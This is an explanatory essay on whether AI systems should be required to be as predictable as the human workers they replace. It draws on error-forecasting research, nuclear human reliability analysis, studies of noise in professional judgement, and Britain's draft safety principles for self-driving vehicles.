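# Should AI have to be as predictable as the people it replaces?

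## What it means for a worker or a machine to be predictable

Forecastability is how well an informed observer can predict what a person or a system will do, or which cases they will get wrong. Working life depends on it. Supervisors know which files a new employee is likely to find difficult, so they check those again, and drivers pull out on a green light because they expect the cross traffic to stop. A forecastability requirement for artificial intelligence (AI) would allow a system to take over a person's job only if others can forecast its behaviour and errors at least as well as the person's.

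The more familiar demand is that AI be as accurate or as safe as people. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), from the American robotaxi company, notes that many people want automated vehicles to be "at least as safe as a human driver", and that nobody had yet presented fully satisfactory metrics for the comparison. Such a standard limits how much goes wrong, but a car could meet it and still crash where nobody expected it to.

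Accuracy scores also don't show where failures will occur. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Both fail equally often, but the first fails on a fixed set of tasks that its users can identify, while the second can fail on any task. An employer can give the identifiable tasks to staff and the rest to the first agent, but can't divide the work this way with the second.

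*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which tries to found a research field on the subject, argues that predictability should take priority over performance. But by the paper's own mathematics, a system that fails every time is perfectly predictable, so predictability is not enough by itself. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) distinguishes predictability from reliability for the same reason. A predictability requirement therefore makes sense only if there is also a limit on errors.

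Requiring AI to be predictable would not require it to make the same kinds of errors as people. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calculator, which is nothing like a person but behaves just as its users expect. In the paper's experiment, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid money for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Failing on simple diagrams is less humanlike than failing on complex ones, but the average bids were 23 and 25 cents respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. This may be because the two patterns were about equally easy to notice.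 The stakes were small, and people may react differently when a strange error can injure them.

### The basic terms

The error rate is the share of cases, hours or miles in which something goes wrong. An insurance assessor who decides 100 of 1,000 claims wrongly has an error rate of 10%. The error distribution is how those errors are spread across types of case, times and degrees of harm. All 100 might involve flood damage, or be made late on Fridays, or consist of 90 trivial underpayments and 10 refusals that ruin the claimant.

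*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the difference with six imaginary self-driving systems, A to F, each with an average performance of 62.5%. A's performance depends on how winding the road is, B's on how foggy it is, and C's and D's on both. No simple formula captures the pattern of E's or F's performance. A passenger who can see the road and the weather knows when to ride with A but has little idea when to ride with E.

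Consistency is the degree to which repeated attempts at the same task under the same conditions give the same result. Rabanser and colleagues include it among twelve metrics of agent reliability. Their example of inconsistency is a claims agent that approves a claim on one run and denies the identical claim on the next.

Bias is the part of error that stays the same on every attempt, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Suppose the right payment on a claim is £1,000. An assessor who always pays £1,100 makes an error that is all bias. Another who pays £1,100 half the time and £900 the other half is right on average, so the error is all variance. The mean squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the variance, is 10,000 for both.

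*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies this split to language models by sampling at least 30 answers to each question. A model shows bias if it keeps picking the same wrong option, and variance if its answers vary between samples. In tests on models released in 2025, variance made up a larger share of a model's error the longer it reasoned or the more actions it took. That share can rise even while the total error falls. The split matters for prediction because a supervisor can learn a bias and allow for it, but even someone who knows the erratic assessor perfectly cannot tell whether the next payment will be too high or too low.

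Even a consistent program can be hard to forecast. It may give the same answers on every run and still get some claims wrong that nobody could have identified beforehand. Watching it helps only if the same claims, or recognisably similar ones, come up again.

An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual success rate, so that when it reports 80% confidence, it succeeds about 80% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. A forecaster who knows that the assessor errs on 10% of claims can give every claim a 10% chance of error and be perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone choose which claims to check. Rabanser and colleagues separately measure the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, which they call discrimination.

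The Brier score reflects both. It is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an error a probability of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the error occurs and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The best attainable score is often above zero. For a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calculates the score of a forecaster who knows the bias exactly as 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.21.

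The same paper uses this to define a system's unpredictability as the expected score of the best permitted forecaster, given limits on the forecasters' data, computing power or time. That is, Q = min E[S(p̂, v)], where p̂ ranges over the permitted forecasters, v is the outcome and S is a scoring rule such as the Brier score. A system's unpredictability therefore depends on which forecasters are permitted. In the driving illustration, a forecaster who may look at only one feature of the journey predicts A well and C poorly, while one who may look at two predicts both well.

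The score also has to come from real forecasts, because people are bad at judging how well they can predict. In *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026), 200 participants predicted the output of a program that classifies the sentiment of texts. Explanations of the program's decisions changed how predictable it felt but not how often participants predicted it correctly. More randomness made their predictions worse, yet the program didn't feel less predictable to them.

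### Single actions, the place of errors, and totals

Someone who calls a worker predictable may mean that any of three things can be forecast. The first is a single action, such as the next turn a taxi driver takes. The second is which cases the worker will get wrong, such as the streets where the driver gets lost. The third is the total number of errors over many cases, such as how many late arrivals the taxi firm will have next year. A person who can forecast one of these well may not be able to forecast the others.

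A chess program's results can be predictable even when its moves are not. In 1997 IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly could have played as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers were far weaker players, so they had to give up predicting its moves by intuition, but they could still predict that it would steer towards a win. Similarly, someone who cannot predict a modern engine's moves can forecast its results over 1,000 games against amateurs almost perfectly.

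Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same observation about people in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A visitor to a strange city gets a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor cannot predict which way the car will turn at any junction but is confident that it will reach the airport, because the visitor believes that the friend wants them to catch the flight and knows the city well enough to get them there. If either belief is wrong, that confidence is unfounded. A chess engine is an unusually easy case because the rules of chess define what counts as winning.

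People's chess moves are also hard to predict. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents the most accurate published predictor of human play. On 884,049 positions from fast online games, excluding openings and moves made in time trouble, it predicted the player's move 57.1% of the time; the previous record was 55.9%. Requiring machines to be as predictable as people in single actions would therefore set a fairly low bar, at least in chess.

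Software can also be predicted in a way that people can't. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim about unforeseeable moves to people working "without machine aid". If an engine behaves the same way on every run, anyone with a copy can learn its next move by running the copy. But running the copy doesn't show whether the move is a mistake, which is what people want to predict in most jobs.

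### Two workers with the same error rate

Suppose a person and a model decide the same 1,000 claims and each gets 100 wrong. The person makes 90 of those errors on the 200 claims that anyone in the office would recognise as hard, and 10 on the other 800. The model errs on 10% of claims of every kind, and nobody has found a pattern in its errors.

The best forecast for a group of similar cases is the group's error rate, p, and its expected Brier score is p(1 − p). The person errs on 45% of the hard claims and 1.25% of the rest, so the person's expected score is 0.2 × 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.0125 × 0.9875, or about 0.059. The model's is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

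| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 200 hard claims | 90 | about 20 |
| Errors in the other 800 | 10 | about 80 |
| Best attainable Brier score | 0.059 | 0.09 |
| Errors left after a perfect check of the hard claims | 10 | about 80 |

A supervisor who checks the 200 hard claims catches 90 of the person's errors and about 20 of the model's. To catch 90 of the model's, the supervisor would have to check about 900 claims.

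If each error is independent of the others, the annual total for either the person or the model will usually be within 15 or 20 of the expected 100, so a finance director could budget for the model nearly as well as for the person. Independence is a large assumption for software, because software can have shared failures, in which one fault makes many copies of a system, or several systems, fail in the same way. A single bad update could push the model's total far outside that range.

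The example supports limited conclusions because the model's errors are patternless only to the people now looking at them. If an engineer discovers that nearly all the errors involve claims with two dates, the model becomes easier to forecast than the person, even though the model hasn't changed.

A raw Brier score also falls when errors become rarer, even if no one can tell where they are. A model that erred at random on 1% of claims would score 0.0099, far better than the person, but its supervisor would still not know which claims to check. Brier skill scores correct for this by measuring the gain over a forecaster who knows only the error rate. Even with no checking, though, that model would make only 10 errors in 1,000 claims, as many as the person leaves after a supervisor has checked 200. A low enough error rate can therefore substitute for forecastability, provided the remaining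 errors are no more harmful.

### Which people set the baseline

Whether a system is as predictable as a person depends on which people it is compared with. The human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same job. In driving, the average is a low standard, since "average drivers" include people who are impaired, distracted or intoxicated, as the British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) observes. British law instead requires self-driving vehicles to drive at least as well as a "careful and competent" driver, a standard the government places above the average. Licensed drivers also vary widely, since people keep learning after the test and, as *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* notes, do so at very uneven rates. The Dutch vehicle authority looks to a higher standard, that of a driver good enough to enter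 training as a driving examiner.

An unimpaired baseline can be better than any real driver. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, compare Waymo's software with a simulated driver who is never impaired and always has eyes on the danger. They acknowledge that no such driver exists, because everyone looks away sometimes. The simulation also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turns out best, which no human driver can do. In reconstructions of fatal collisions started by another road user, this simulated driver prevented 84% of the serious injury risk.

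Tests of general ability show the same spread. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns that a baseline of the whole world population would make "human level" easier for AI to reach, because it would include babies and people with age-related cognitive decline. At the expert end, *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, recruited 24 researchers and used the best human attempt on each task as its baseline.

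These baselines all measure performance, and several are poorly suited to measuring forecastability. When the baseline is the best attempt on each task, each attempt may come from a different expert, so there is no single worker whose habits anyone could learn. Drunkenness, fatigue and inexperience cause many driving errors, but an observer who knows the driver's condition can partly predict them. A baseline that excludes these errors has fewer errors overall, but those that remain may well be harder to predict. A regulator who picks a stricter baseline for safety could therefore also be picking a looser one for forecastability.

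### Who relies on the forecasts

Supervisors need to know where errors will occur. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe a person who receives an AI's recommendations and must decide when to override them, which depends on knowing when the AI errs. In experiments, they found that team performance varied with how simply the conditions under which the AI fails could be described, and with how random its failures were under those conditions. If nobody reviews the output, errors must be predicted before deployment. Rabanser and colleagues argue that people may accept an assistant that fails on one task in ten without warning, but not an agent that does so while working on its own.

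An insurer can price a policy from total claims, with little concern for which journey goes wrong. Its greatest fear is one failure that causes many claims at once. The individual case matters for liability, which generally depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes asking whether any diligent prediction method available could have foreseen it, not only whether the system's designers could have.

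Bystanders need to predict single actions. A pedestrian at a crossing has a second or two to judge whether an approaching car will stop, and usually knows nothing about the car's record.

Regulators need to know how well a system performs overall and under which conditions it performs badly. Kusano and colleagues compare Waymo's software with their simulated driver within groups of similar scenarios, so that a good overall average cannot hide poor performance in one group, such as conflicts with cyclists. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* suggests mapping a system's "validity envelope", the conditions under which a forecaster can reliably expect it to work well enough. A regulator could then permit an imperfect system inside the envelope and forbid it elsewhere.

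## How well people's errors at work can be forecast

We can't require AI to be as predictable as people without knowing how predictable people are. Nuclear engineers have worked on that question for decades, because operators' mistakes can turn a breakdown into a disaster and such emergencies are too rare for good statistics. They estimate the chance of a mistake with a family of methods called human reliability analysis (HRA). According to HPOG's *Human reliability analysis*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, all these methods are based on the principles that any task has some probability of failure even in the best conditions and that worse conditions raise it.

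The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) has the longest record of use of any method. It comes from Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, and Kelly and Boring (2009) summarise it in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). An analyst divides a task into steps and looks up a basic error probability for each. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for stress, the type of task and the operator's experience, and adjusts them again where failure at one step affects the chance of failure at the next. Adding up the probabilities of all the routes to failure gives the probability of failing the whole task. The basic probabilities come partly from data on reactor control rooms, bomb-building and chemical processing, and partly from expert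 estimates.

One of the course's sample tasks is to isolate a reactor's main cooling circuit from another circuit. The operators must restore signal power, restore control power and close at least one of two valves. The probability of failure is 0.01 for each power step and for the first valve. If they fail to close the first valve, the probability of failing on the second is 0.5, presumably because someone who has overlooked one valve may well overlook the other. The probability of failing on both valves is therefore 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and the total is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.025, or one failure in 40 attempts.

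SPAR-H, a simplified method based on THERP, shows how the adjustments work. It starts with a failure probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. In an example from Kelly and Boring, a plant loses its service water, which cools equipment, and the operators must restore it. They have barely enough time (×10), are under high stress (×2) and face a highly complex job (×5), so the probability of failure is 0.001 × 10 × 2 × 5 = 0.1. The example leaves out diagnosis, which Kelly and Boring assume is easy. Poor training would also multiply the probability of failure, by 3 for an action and by 10 for a diagnosis.

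An estimate of 0.1 means that typical operators are expected to fail about one time in ten in that situation. It doesn't help predict which operators will fail, or when.

### Tests against real operators

American reactor operators periodically take a simulator examination to keep their licences. *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure* (Gore, Dukelow and colleagues, 1995) used the results to test ASEP, a shorter version of THERP. Operators had failed 45 of 4,071 critical tasks, or 1.1%. Licence examiners applied ASEP to a random sample of 162 tasks and to all 45 failures. On average, the predicted failure rate was about twice the real one. The estimates were close for tasks with a low predicted probability of failure and much too high for the others. Still, tasks with higher predictions tended to have higher failure rates. The examiners knew little about the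 design of each plant, so their estimates may be less accurate than those from a full analysis.

The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) was the first major study to compare forecasts of human error with how real crews handled simulated accidents. Fourteen licensed crews worked in a full-scope reactor simulator at Halden in Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts from regulators, industry and research institutes produced 14 sets of forecasts, covering 15 ways a crew could fail. The crews had no warning of what would happen, and the staff who scored the crews had not seen the forecasts.

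There were two kinds of accident, each with a basic and a complex version. In one, a tube burst inside a steam generator, and the crew had to identify and isolate the damaged generator. All 14 crews did this in the basic version, although one took too long. In the complex version, a steam pipe also broke and the usual radiation readings were missing. Seven crews failed to isolate the generator in time, though all of them eventually did so. One team of analysts had put the probability of failure at 0.02.

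Another team, which also used ASEP, made several forecasts that the study's assessors criticised:

| What the crew had to do | Predicted probability of failure | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a leaking relief valve within five minutes | 0.025 | 7 of 7 |
| Reduce pressure quickly, complex version | 0.025 | 2 of 14 |
| Reduce pressure quickly, basic version | 0.004 | 1 of 14 |
| Start emergency cooling after missing an earlier deadline | 0.31 | 0 of 7 |

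The forecast for the leaking valve was the most clearly wrong. A forecast of 0.025 for an event that happens every time has a Brier score of 0.95, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5. The emergency cooling forecast overestimated the chance of failure. In the complex version of the other accident, a loss of the water supply to the steam generators, two of the three water-level readings were faulty. Seven of ten crews started emergency cooling too late to stop the generators boiling dry. All seven still started it in time to protect the reactor core, although most analysts had assumed that a crew that had failed once was more likely to fail again.

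The analysts also disagreed widely with each other. Even without the highest and lowest forecasts for each task, the forecasts typically differed by a factor of about 100 for the burst tube and about 10 for the loss of water. For the burst tube, one team might expect a crew to fail once in 10 attempts and another once in 1,000. No method was consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, so a regulator could not fix the forecasts by scaling them all up or down. Most methods had only one team using them, so it's hard to know how much of the disagreement came from the methods and how much from the people.

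As a group, though, the analysts did better, ranking the four hardest burst-tube tasks in roughly the right order. Some teams also described in advance how crews would get into difficulty, often correctly, but these teams' probabilities were not necessarily more accurate. The NRC study concludes that HRA can predict crew performance but needs important improvements.

The small number of crews limits what the study can show about easy tasks. If none of 14 crews fails, the true probability of failure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.13, so forecasts that differ a thousandfold can all fit the result. The evidence is much stronger for the hard tasks, but Halden's staff designed some of these to produce failures.

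That may explain why ASEP overestimated failures in the licence examinations and badly underestimated them on Halden's hardest tasks. Operators passed 99% of the examination tasks. At Halden, faulty instruments hid the signs crews use to choose an emergency procedure. In the burst-tube accident, crews had to keep working out what was wrong after they had started on the procedures, but both ASEP teams had assumed there would be nothing left to diagnose by then. One of the teams included diagnosis when it analysed the loss of water and identified the causes of difficulty much better, although it had also seen the earlier results by then.

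Crews' failures were easier to forecast in one of the two hardest burst-tube tasks than in the other. In the task with the leaking valve, every crew moved on to the next steps of the procedure and missed the leak. Someone who understood what the crews would see and read in those five minutes could have predicted failure with near certainty. In the other, where the signs of the damaged generator were hidden, half the crews failed. A forecaster who knew that rate exactly, but nothing about the individual crews, would have scored 0.25, no better than someone who knew nothing.

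### Professionals who judge the same case

Other research examines how much professionals disagree when they judge identical cases. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call this unwanted variation noise and measure it with a noise audit. Kahneman told the marketing magazine Contagious, in *Expert Perspectives*, that the idea came from consulting for a large insurance company. He asked many of its underwriters, who set the price of policies, to put dollar values on the same realistic cases.

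The median difference between underwriters was 55%, according to *How noisy is your company* in strategy+business. If that is a share of the average price, one underwriter might charge $8,000 for a policy and another $14,000. Among claims adjusters, who decide payouts, the median difference was 43%. When Kahneman and colleagues asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much they expected experts to differ, the median answer was 10%. Here, as in the experiment by Schuff and colleagues with explanations of software, people judged predictability poorly.

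Criminal sentencing shows similar variation. Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book *Noise* describes a study in which judges sentenced the same kinds of criminal case. The average sentence was seven years, and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. Radiologists also disagree about the same scans.

These figures measure disagreement, not error, because nobody knows the correct sentence or price. Disagreement still makes decisions harder to forecast. A defendant who doesn't know which judge will hear the case can't predict the sentence well, even with a lawyer who has studied the facts carefully.

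Much of that uncertainty could disappear once the defendant learns the judge's name. Suppose an insurance office has two claims assessors, one who always pays £1,100 on a certain kind of claim and one who always pays £900. For a claimant who may get either of them, the payment is as hard to predict as it is with the erratic assessor in the earlier example, who switches at random between the two amounts. But a manager who knows which of the two has the file can predict the payment exactly, which no one can do with the erratic assessor. One person's inconsistency over time is therefore a problem for everyone who has to make a forecast, whereas differences between people are a problem mainly for outsiders.

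Kahneman and colleagues use "noise" both for different judges giving different sentences for the same crime and for one judge deciding differently in the morning and the afternoon. A simple audit can't fully separate the two. If two underwriters price a policy differently, they may have a lasting disagreement about that kind of risk, or one may have been having a bad day. To find out, the auditor has to give the same people the same cases again, after they have had time to forget their first answers. Without such repeats, the insurance and sentencing figures show how unpredictable the profession is to its customers, but probably overstate how unpredictable each member is to close colleagues.

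### Conditions that make errors more likely

Some of the variation within a person has known causes. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), another HRA method, lists conditions that raise the chance of error. In *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, Bell and Williams (2016) checked that list against some 25,000 papers and other sources, of which 180 met their standards. The table combines some of their figures, which are upper limits, with Kelly and Boring's multipliers for SPAR-H.

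| Condition | Errors multiply by | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar task | up to 17 | HEART |
| Time pressure | up to 11 | HEART |
| Barely enough time | 10 | SPAR-H |
| Low experience or training | 3 (actions), 10 (diagnosis) | SPAR-H |
| Reduced fitness for duty | 5 | SPAR-H |
| Distraction | up to 4 | HEART |
| Working at 3 a.m. instead of 4 p.m. | 2.4 | HEART |
| Boredom | about 1.4 | HEART |
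| Each 24 hours without sleep | 1.2 | HEART |

SPAR-H would count an operator too drunk to work as unfit for duty and put the probability of failure at 1. The other effects are less certain than the table suggests. Bell and Williams write that the real doubt is about the size of each effect, not whether it exists. They raised the multiplier for emotional stress from 1.3 to 2 based on only a few studies.

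A supervisor can know many of these conditions in advance from the rota, the staff records and the workload, which helps in forecasting the total number of errors. If a worker errs on 1% of cases at 4 p.m. and 2.4% at 3 a.m., the supervisor can expect more than twice as many errors from the same amount of work at night. Knowing the hour hardly helps in forecasting which cases will go wrong, because even at 3 a.m. nearly 98% go right. With equal numbers of cases at the two hours, a forecaster who knows only the average error rate has an expected Brier score of 0.01671. Knowing the hour lowers it to 0.01666, an improvement of 0.3%.

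It would take a much stronger influence to produce the error rates of the imaginary claims assessor, who errs on 45% of hard claims and 1.25% of the rest. That is a 36-fold difference, about twice the largest multiplier in the table. Error rates can differ that much between tasks. Kelly and Boring give a range from one error in 100,000 attempts for exceptionally good performance to an error every time for very poor performance, and HPOG quotes a HEART average error probability of 0.16 for complex tasks that need a high level of understanding and skill. Several bad conditions can also coincide, as in the service-water example. The difficulty of the work is therefore usually a better guide to which cases to check than the worker's tiredness.

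Better data could improve the estimates. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still lists scarce high-quality data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's main limitations. But even a perfect table of multipliers would leave some variation unexplained, because people in the same conditions don't all act alike.

All the crews at Halden came from the same plant and faced the same accidents. In the basic version of the burst-tube accident, they had to cool the reactor quickly, and the procedure told them to release steam at the maximum rate. Four of the 14 crews did this when the pressure difference was too large, which set off an automatic system that closed the steam lines. Three of those four did not immediately realise what had happened. Other crews followed the same instruction no more carefully but avoided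 the problem because their pressure difference was smaller. Crews that began with the same accident could soon face plants in different states, partly because of their own earlier actions.

The NRC study attributes other differences between crews to leadership, communication and how urgently they acted. Most HRA methods assume a typical crew, and the study notes that analysts can rarely observe enough crews to identify lasting traits. A shift manager who has worked with the same people for years might forecast their mistakes better than the analysts did, but the Halden study did not test this.

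## Great Britain's draft standard for self-driving vehicles

British law already measures self-driving vehicles against human drivers, and the government now proposes to ask for predictability as well. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will let the transport secretary authorise vehicles to drive themselves with nobody watching the road. To qualify, a vehicle must be able to travel "to an acceptably safe standard" and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, in the places and conditions where it will be used.

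The Act leaves the details of "acceptably safe" to a statement of safety principles, which the transport secretary must write with two aims. Self-driving vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads must be safer with them than without them. A vehicle that drove slightly worse than a careful person, but mostly carried people who would otherwise have driven drunk, would meet the second aim without meeting the first.

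The Act grew out of a four-year review by the Law Commissions, the official bodies that propose legal reforms in England and Wales and in Scotland. They put forward three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- overall, safer than the average human driver.

Read literally, the no-fault standard allows no crash for which the vehicle is to blame, while the average-driver standard allows any kind of crash, however strange, as long as the total is low enough. Everyone who answered the Commissions' consultation agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest, and the Commissions left the choice to ministers. An earlier government then proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard. In its consultation,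 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. Several wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet the proposed one or that it would reduce collisions.

### A careful driver instead of a number

The Department for Transport published its draft statement on 17 June 2026 in the consultation *Automated vehicles*. The draft keeps the careful and competent driver as the minimum standard. The department considered average driving, which includes drunk and distracted drivers, too low. It decided against a higher standard than careful and competent driving because nobody had offered a way to measure one, and others had listed many of the behaviours suggested for it as careful and competent driving. The department also expected that going beyond international rules would delay the vehicles and their safety benefits.

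The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA), a safety charity, had argued for a higher standard in a 2025 response also titled *Automated vehicles*. It wrote that careful human driving should be "a floor, not a ceiling". RoSPA believed that people tolerate deaths caused by human error more readily than deaths caused by machines, so early crashes could halt the programme. It considered a slower start an acceptable trade-off.

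The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and the Norfolk village of Acle. Drivers and non-drivers met separately. Participants generally supported the standard, but only when it was clear that the standard was higher than average driving. The researchers had shown them a chart making this point, and acknowledge that it may have won more support than the phrase alone would have. One driver complained of "15 different opinions about what it means". Participants also tended to assume that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the crashes they discussed, so some of the public may expect vehicles that hardly ever crash.

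People in the workshops described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and seldom in terms of casualty figures. The department's draft does the same. Some people had asked for a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but the department replied that small early deployments could not produce enough data to test one. RoSPA cites estimates that a British driver has a serious or fatal collision about once every one to two million miles. At those rates, a fleet would have to drive three to six million miles without any such collision to show with 95% confidence that it was safer. With one collision, it would need 4.7 to 9.5 million miles. Careful drivers presumably crash less often, so showing that a fleet was safer than them would take even more miles.

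The department's other reasons were that risk differs between types of road, some police forces have had problems recording collisions, and nobody knows a vehicle's crash record when deciding whether to allow it on the road. The transport secretary will still have to report on the fleet's safety every year.

Instead of setting a target, the department reasons that if each vehicle behaves as careful and competent drivers do, the vehicles together will be as safe as those drivers. Driving examiners make a similar inference about learners, and two government agencies have already adapted the examiners' framework for self-driving vehicles. The inference works for people partly because those who have one ability tend to have related ones. A learner who notices a cyclist at a junction will very probably notice one who is carrying a ladder. Software may not generalise in the same way, and RoSPA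 warns that automated systems can miss or misidentify people in situations that were rare in their training data. A good test drive is therefore weaker evidence about a vehicle's rare failures than about a person's.

### Predictable to other road users

Most of the draft's ten principles describe ordinary good driving, such as obeying traffic law, keeping control and adapting to the weather. Principle 5 is that self-driving vehicles "should behave in a predictable manner". Under the draft, this includes signalling intentions clearly and behaving in a way that other road users understand.

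The idea had come up repeatedly in the government's research. People who answered its 2025 call for evidence listed predictable driving alongside smooth braking and cornering. In the workshops, drivers in all three places tended to name predictability as a mark of a careful and competent driver. Non-drivers did not commonly name it, although pedestrians depend on it heavily.

Principle 5 concerns single actions, such as whether an approaching car will stop, and does little to help a regulator forecast rare failures. Suppose a car stops for pedestrians on 9,999 of every 10,000 occasions, and nobody can explain why it fails on the other one. A pedestrian who gives it a 99.99% chance of stopping has an expected Brier score of about 0.0001, which is almost perfect, so the car is predictable to people on the road by any ordinary standard. A regulator could only guess which occasion will go wrong,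 but the draft's explanation of Principle 5 gives no reason to fail the car.

The reverse can also happen. RoSPA gives the example of a vehicle that follows the rules rigidly and stops abruptly at amber lights, so that a driver behind, who expects it to carry on, runs into it. An engineer who knows the software could forecast that stop every time, but it surprises the person most likely to be hurt.

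Better driving can also surprise other road users. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence* notes that automated vehicles may react to objects that a human driver could not see. A car that brakes for a child hidden behind a van follows Principle 3 by responding to a hazard early, but the driver behind sees no reason for it to brake. The department also expects that vehicles will sometimes stop and wait for remote help where a person would have carried on. If Principle 5 required vehicles to drive exactly as people do, it would discourage useful braking as well as needless stopping. Clear signals can ease the conflict between the two principles, but brake lights give no warning before braking begins.

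Early evidence from London suggests that the problem is real. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), Caroline Russell, chair of the London Assembly Transport Committee, writes that the committee heard about "vehicle hesitancy and unexpected manoeuvres causing risk". This testimony doesn't show how often such manoeuvres happen or whether human drivers make fewer of them. RoSPA proposes a more direct test: researchers would observe pedestrians, cyclists and horse riders around the vehicles and track their eye movements. Doing the same around human drivers would show whether the vehicles are at least as predictable as people. The draft doesn't set such a comparison for Principle 5.

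A regulator could read Principle 5 more broadly because of the word "includes", but both of the draft's examples concern other road users. Other provisions come closer to forecasting failures. Principle 9 requires a vehicle to recognise its limits and to have a plan for when it may exceed them. The Act also requires each authorisation to specify where and in what circumstances the vehicle can drive safely. Together, these requirements could show people where they can rely on the vehicle, like the "validity envelope" proposed in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*. But they depend on someone knowing the limits, and RoSPA points out that many automated systems cannot measure their own uncertainty and so may not recognise when they have misunderstood a situation.

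Failures inside the permitted area are harder to deal with. In the government's summary of responses to the call for evidence, again titled *Automated vehicles*, officials report a warning that automated vehicles may vary less than people and so be "consistently wrong" in certain scenarios. Until someone finds such an error, every copy of the software may repeat it. The Act lets the transport secretary suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation after a single traffic offence, or suspend it on suspicion of one while officials investigate. These powers limit the damage once a failure has appeared.

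The department considered making explainability a principle but left it out. It called explainability a core enabler of AI safety regulation, useful to regulators and crash investigators, and suggested that other parts of the framework could set requirements for it. It proposed to leave out cyber resilience and the ability to drive without human monitoring for similar reasons. Of the 61 people and organisations that answered a question about all three omissions, 61% agreed and 26% disagreed. Those who wanted to include explainability mostly argued that the public would not trust vehicles whose behaviour nobody could explain.

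Explanations would not necessarily make the vehicles easier to predict. In the experiment by Schuff and colleagues, explanations changed how predictable a program felt without improving people's predictions. An investigator has more time and better data than the participants had, and may be able to trace a crash to a cause that other vehicles share. Explainability could then help a regulator predict the next failure, even if it did not help a pedestrian predict what a vehicle will do.

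### Which human drivers count

Principle 10 limits which human driving data a company can use to show that its vehicle is safe. The data should come from comparable places and circumstances, and should sufficiently represent British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". A company could not simply compare its cars' collision rate on quiet, dry streets with the national rate.

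Suitable data will be hard to find. Police can often establish that a driver was drunk, but less easily that one was daydreaming. The call for evidence acknowledged that excluding collisions by impaired, distracted or law-breaking drivers would involve subjective judgement. It also noted that defining the driving environment more narrowly leaves fewer incidents to count. A fair comparison for wet evenings in one London borough, for example, might rest on a handful of crashes.

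Principle 10 also makes foreign evidence less useful. The department cites Waymo's American crash figures as a sign that current vehicles can be safer than the average driver, but acknowledges that other companies' vehicles, or future British services, may perform differently. The London Assembly Transport Committee was unconvinced that safety claims based on American cities would hold on London's complex roads. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless cars arrived there, had also expressed doubts to the committee about the claims themselves.

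Even suitable data can mislead if an analyst combines them into one total. RoSPA warned that aggregate comparisons "risk masking important differences", since human performance varies with experience, impairment and conditions. Suppose that human drivers injure 80 car occupants and 20 cyclists over a certain distance, and automated vehicles injure 30 occupants and 40 cyclists over the same distance. Total injuries fall from 100 to 70, but injuries to cyclists double. Under Principle 6, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The principle therefore covers one part of the error distribution, who gets hurt, but not whether anyone could have known in advance that cyclists would be at greater risk.

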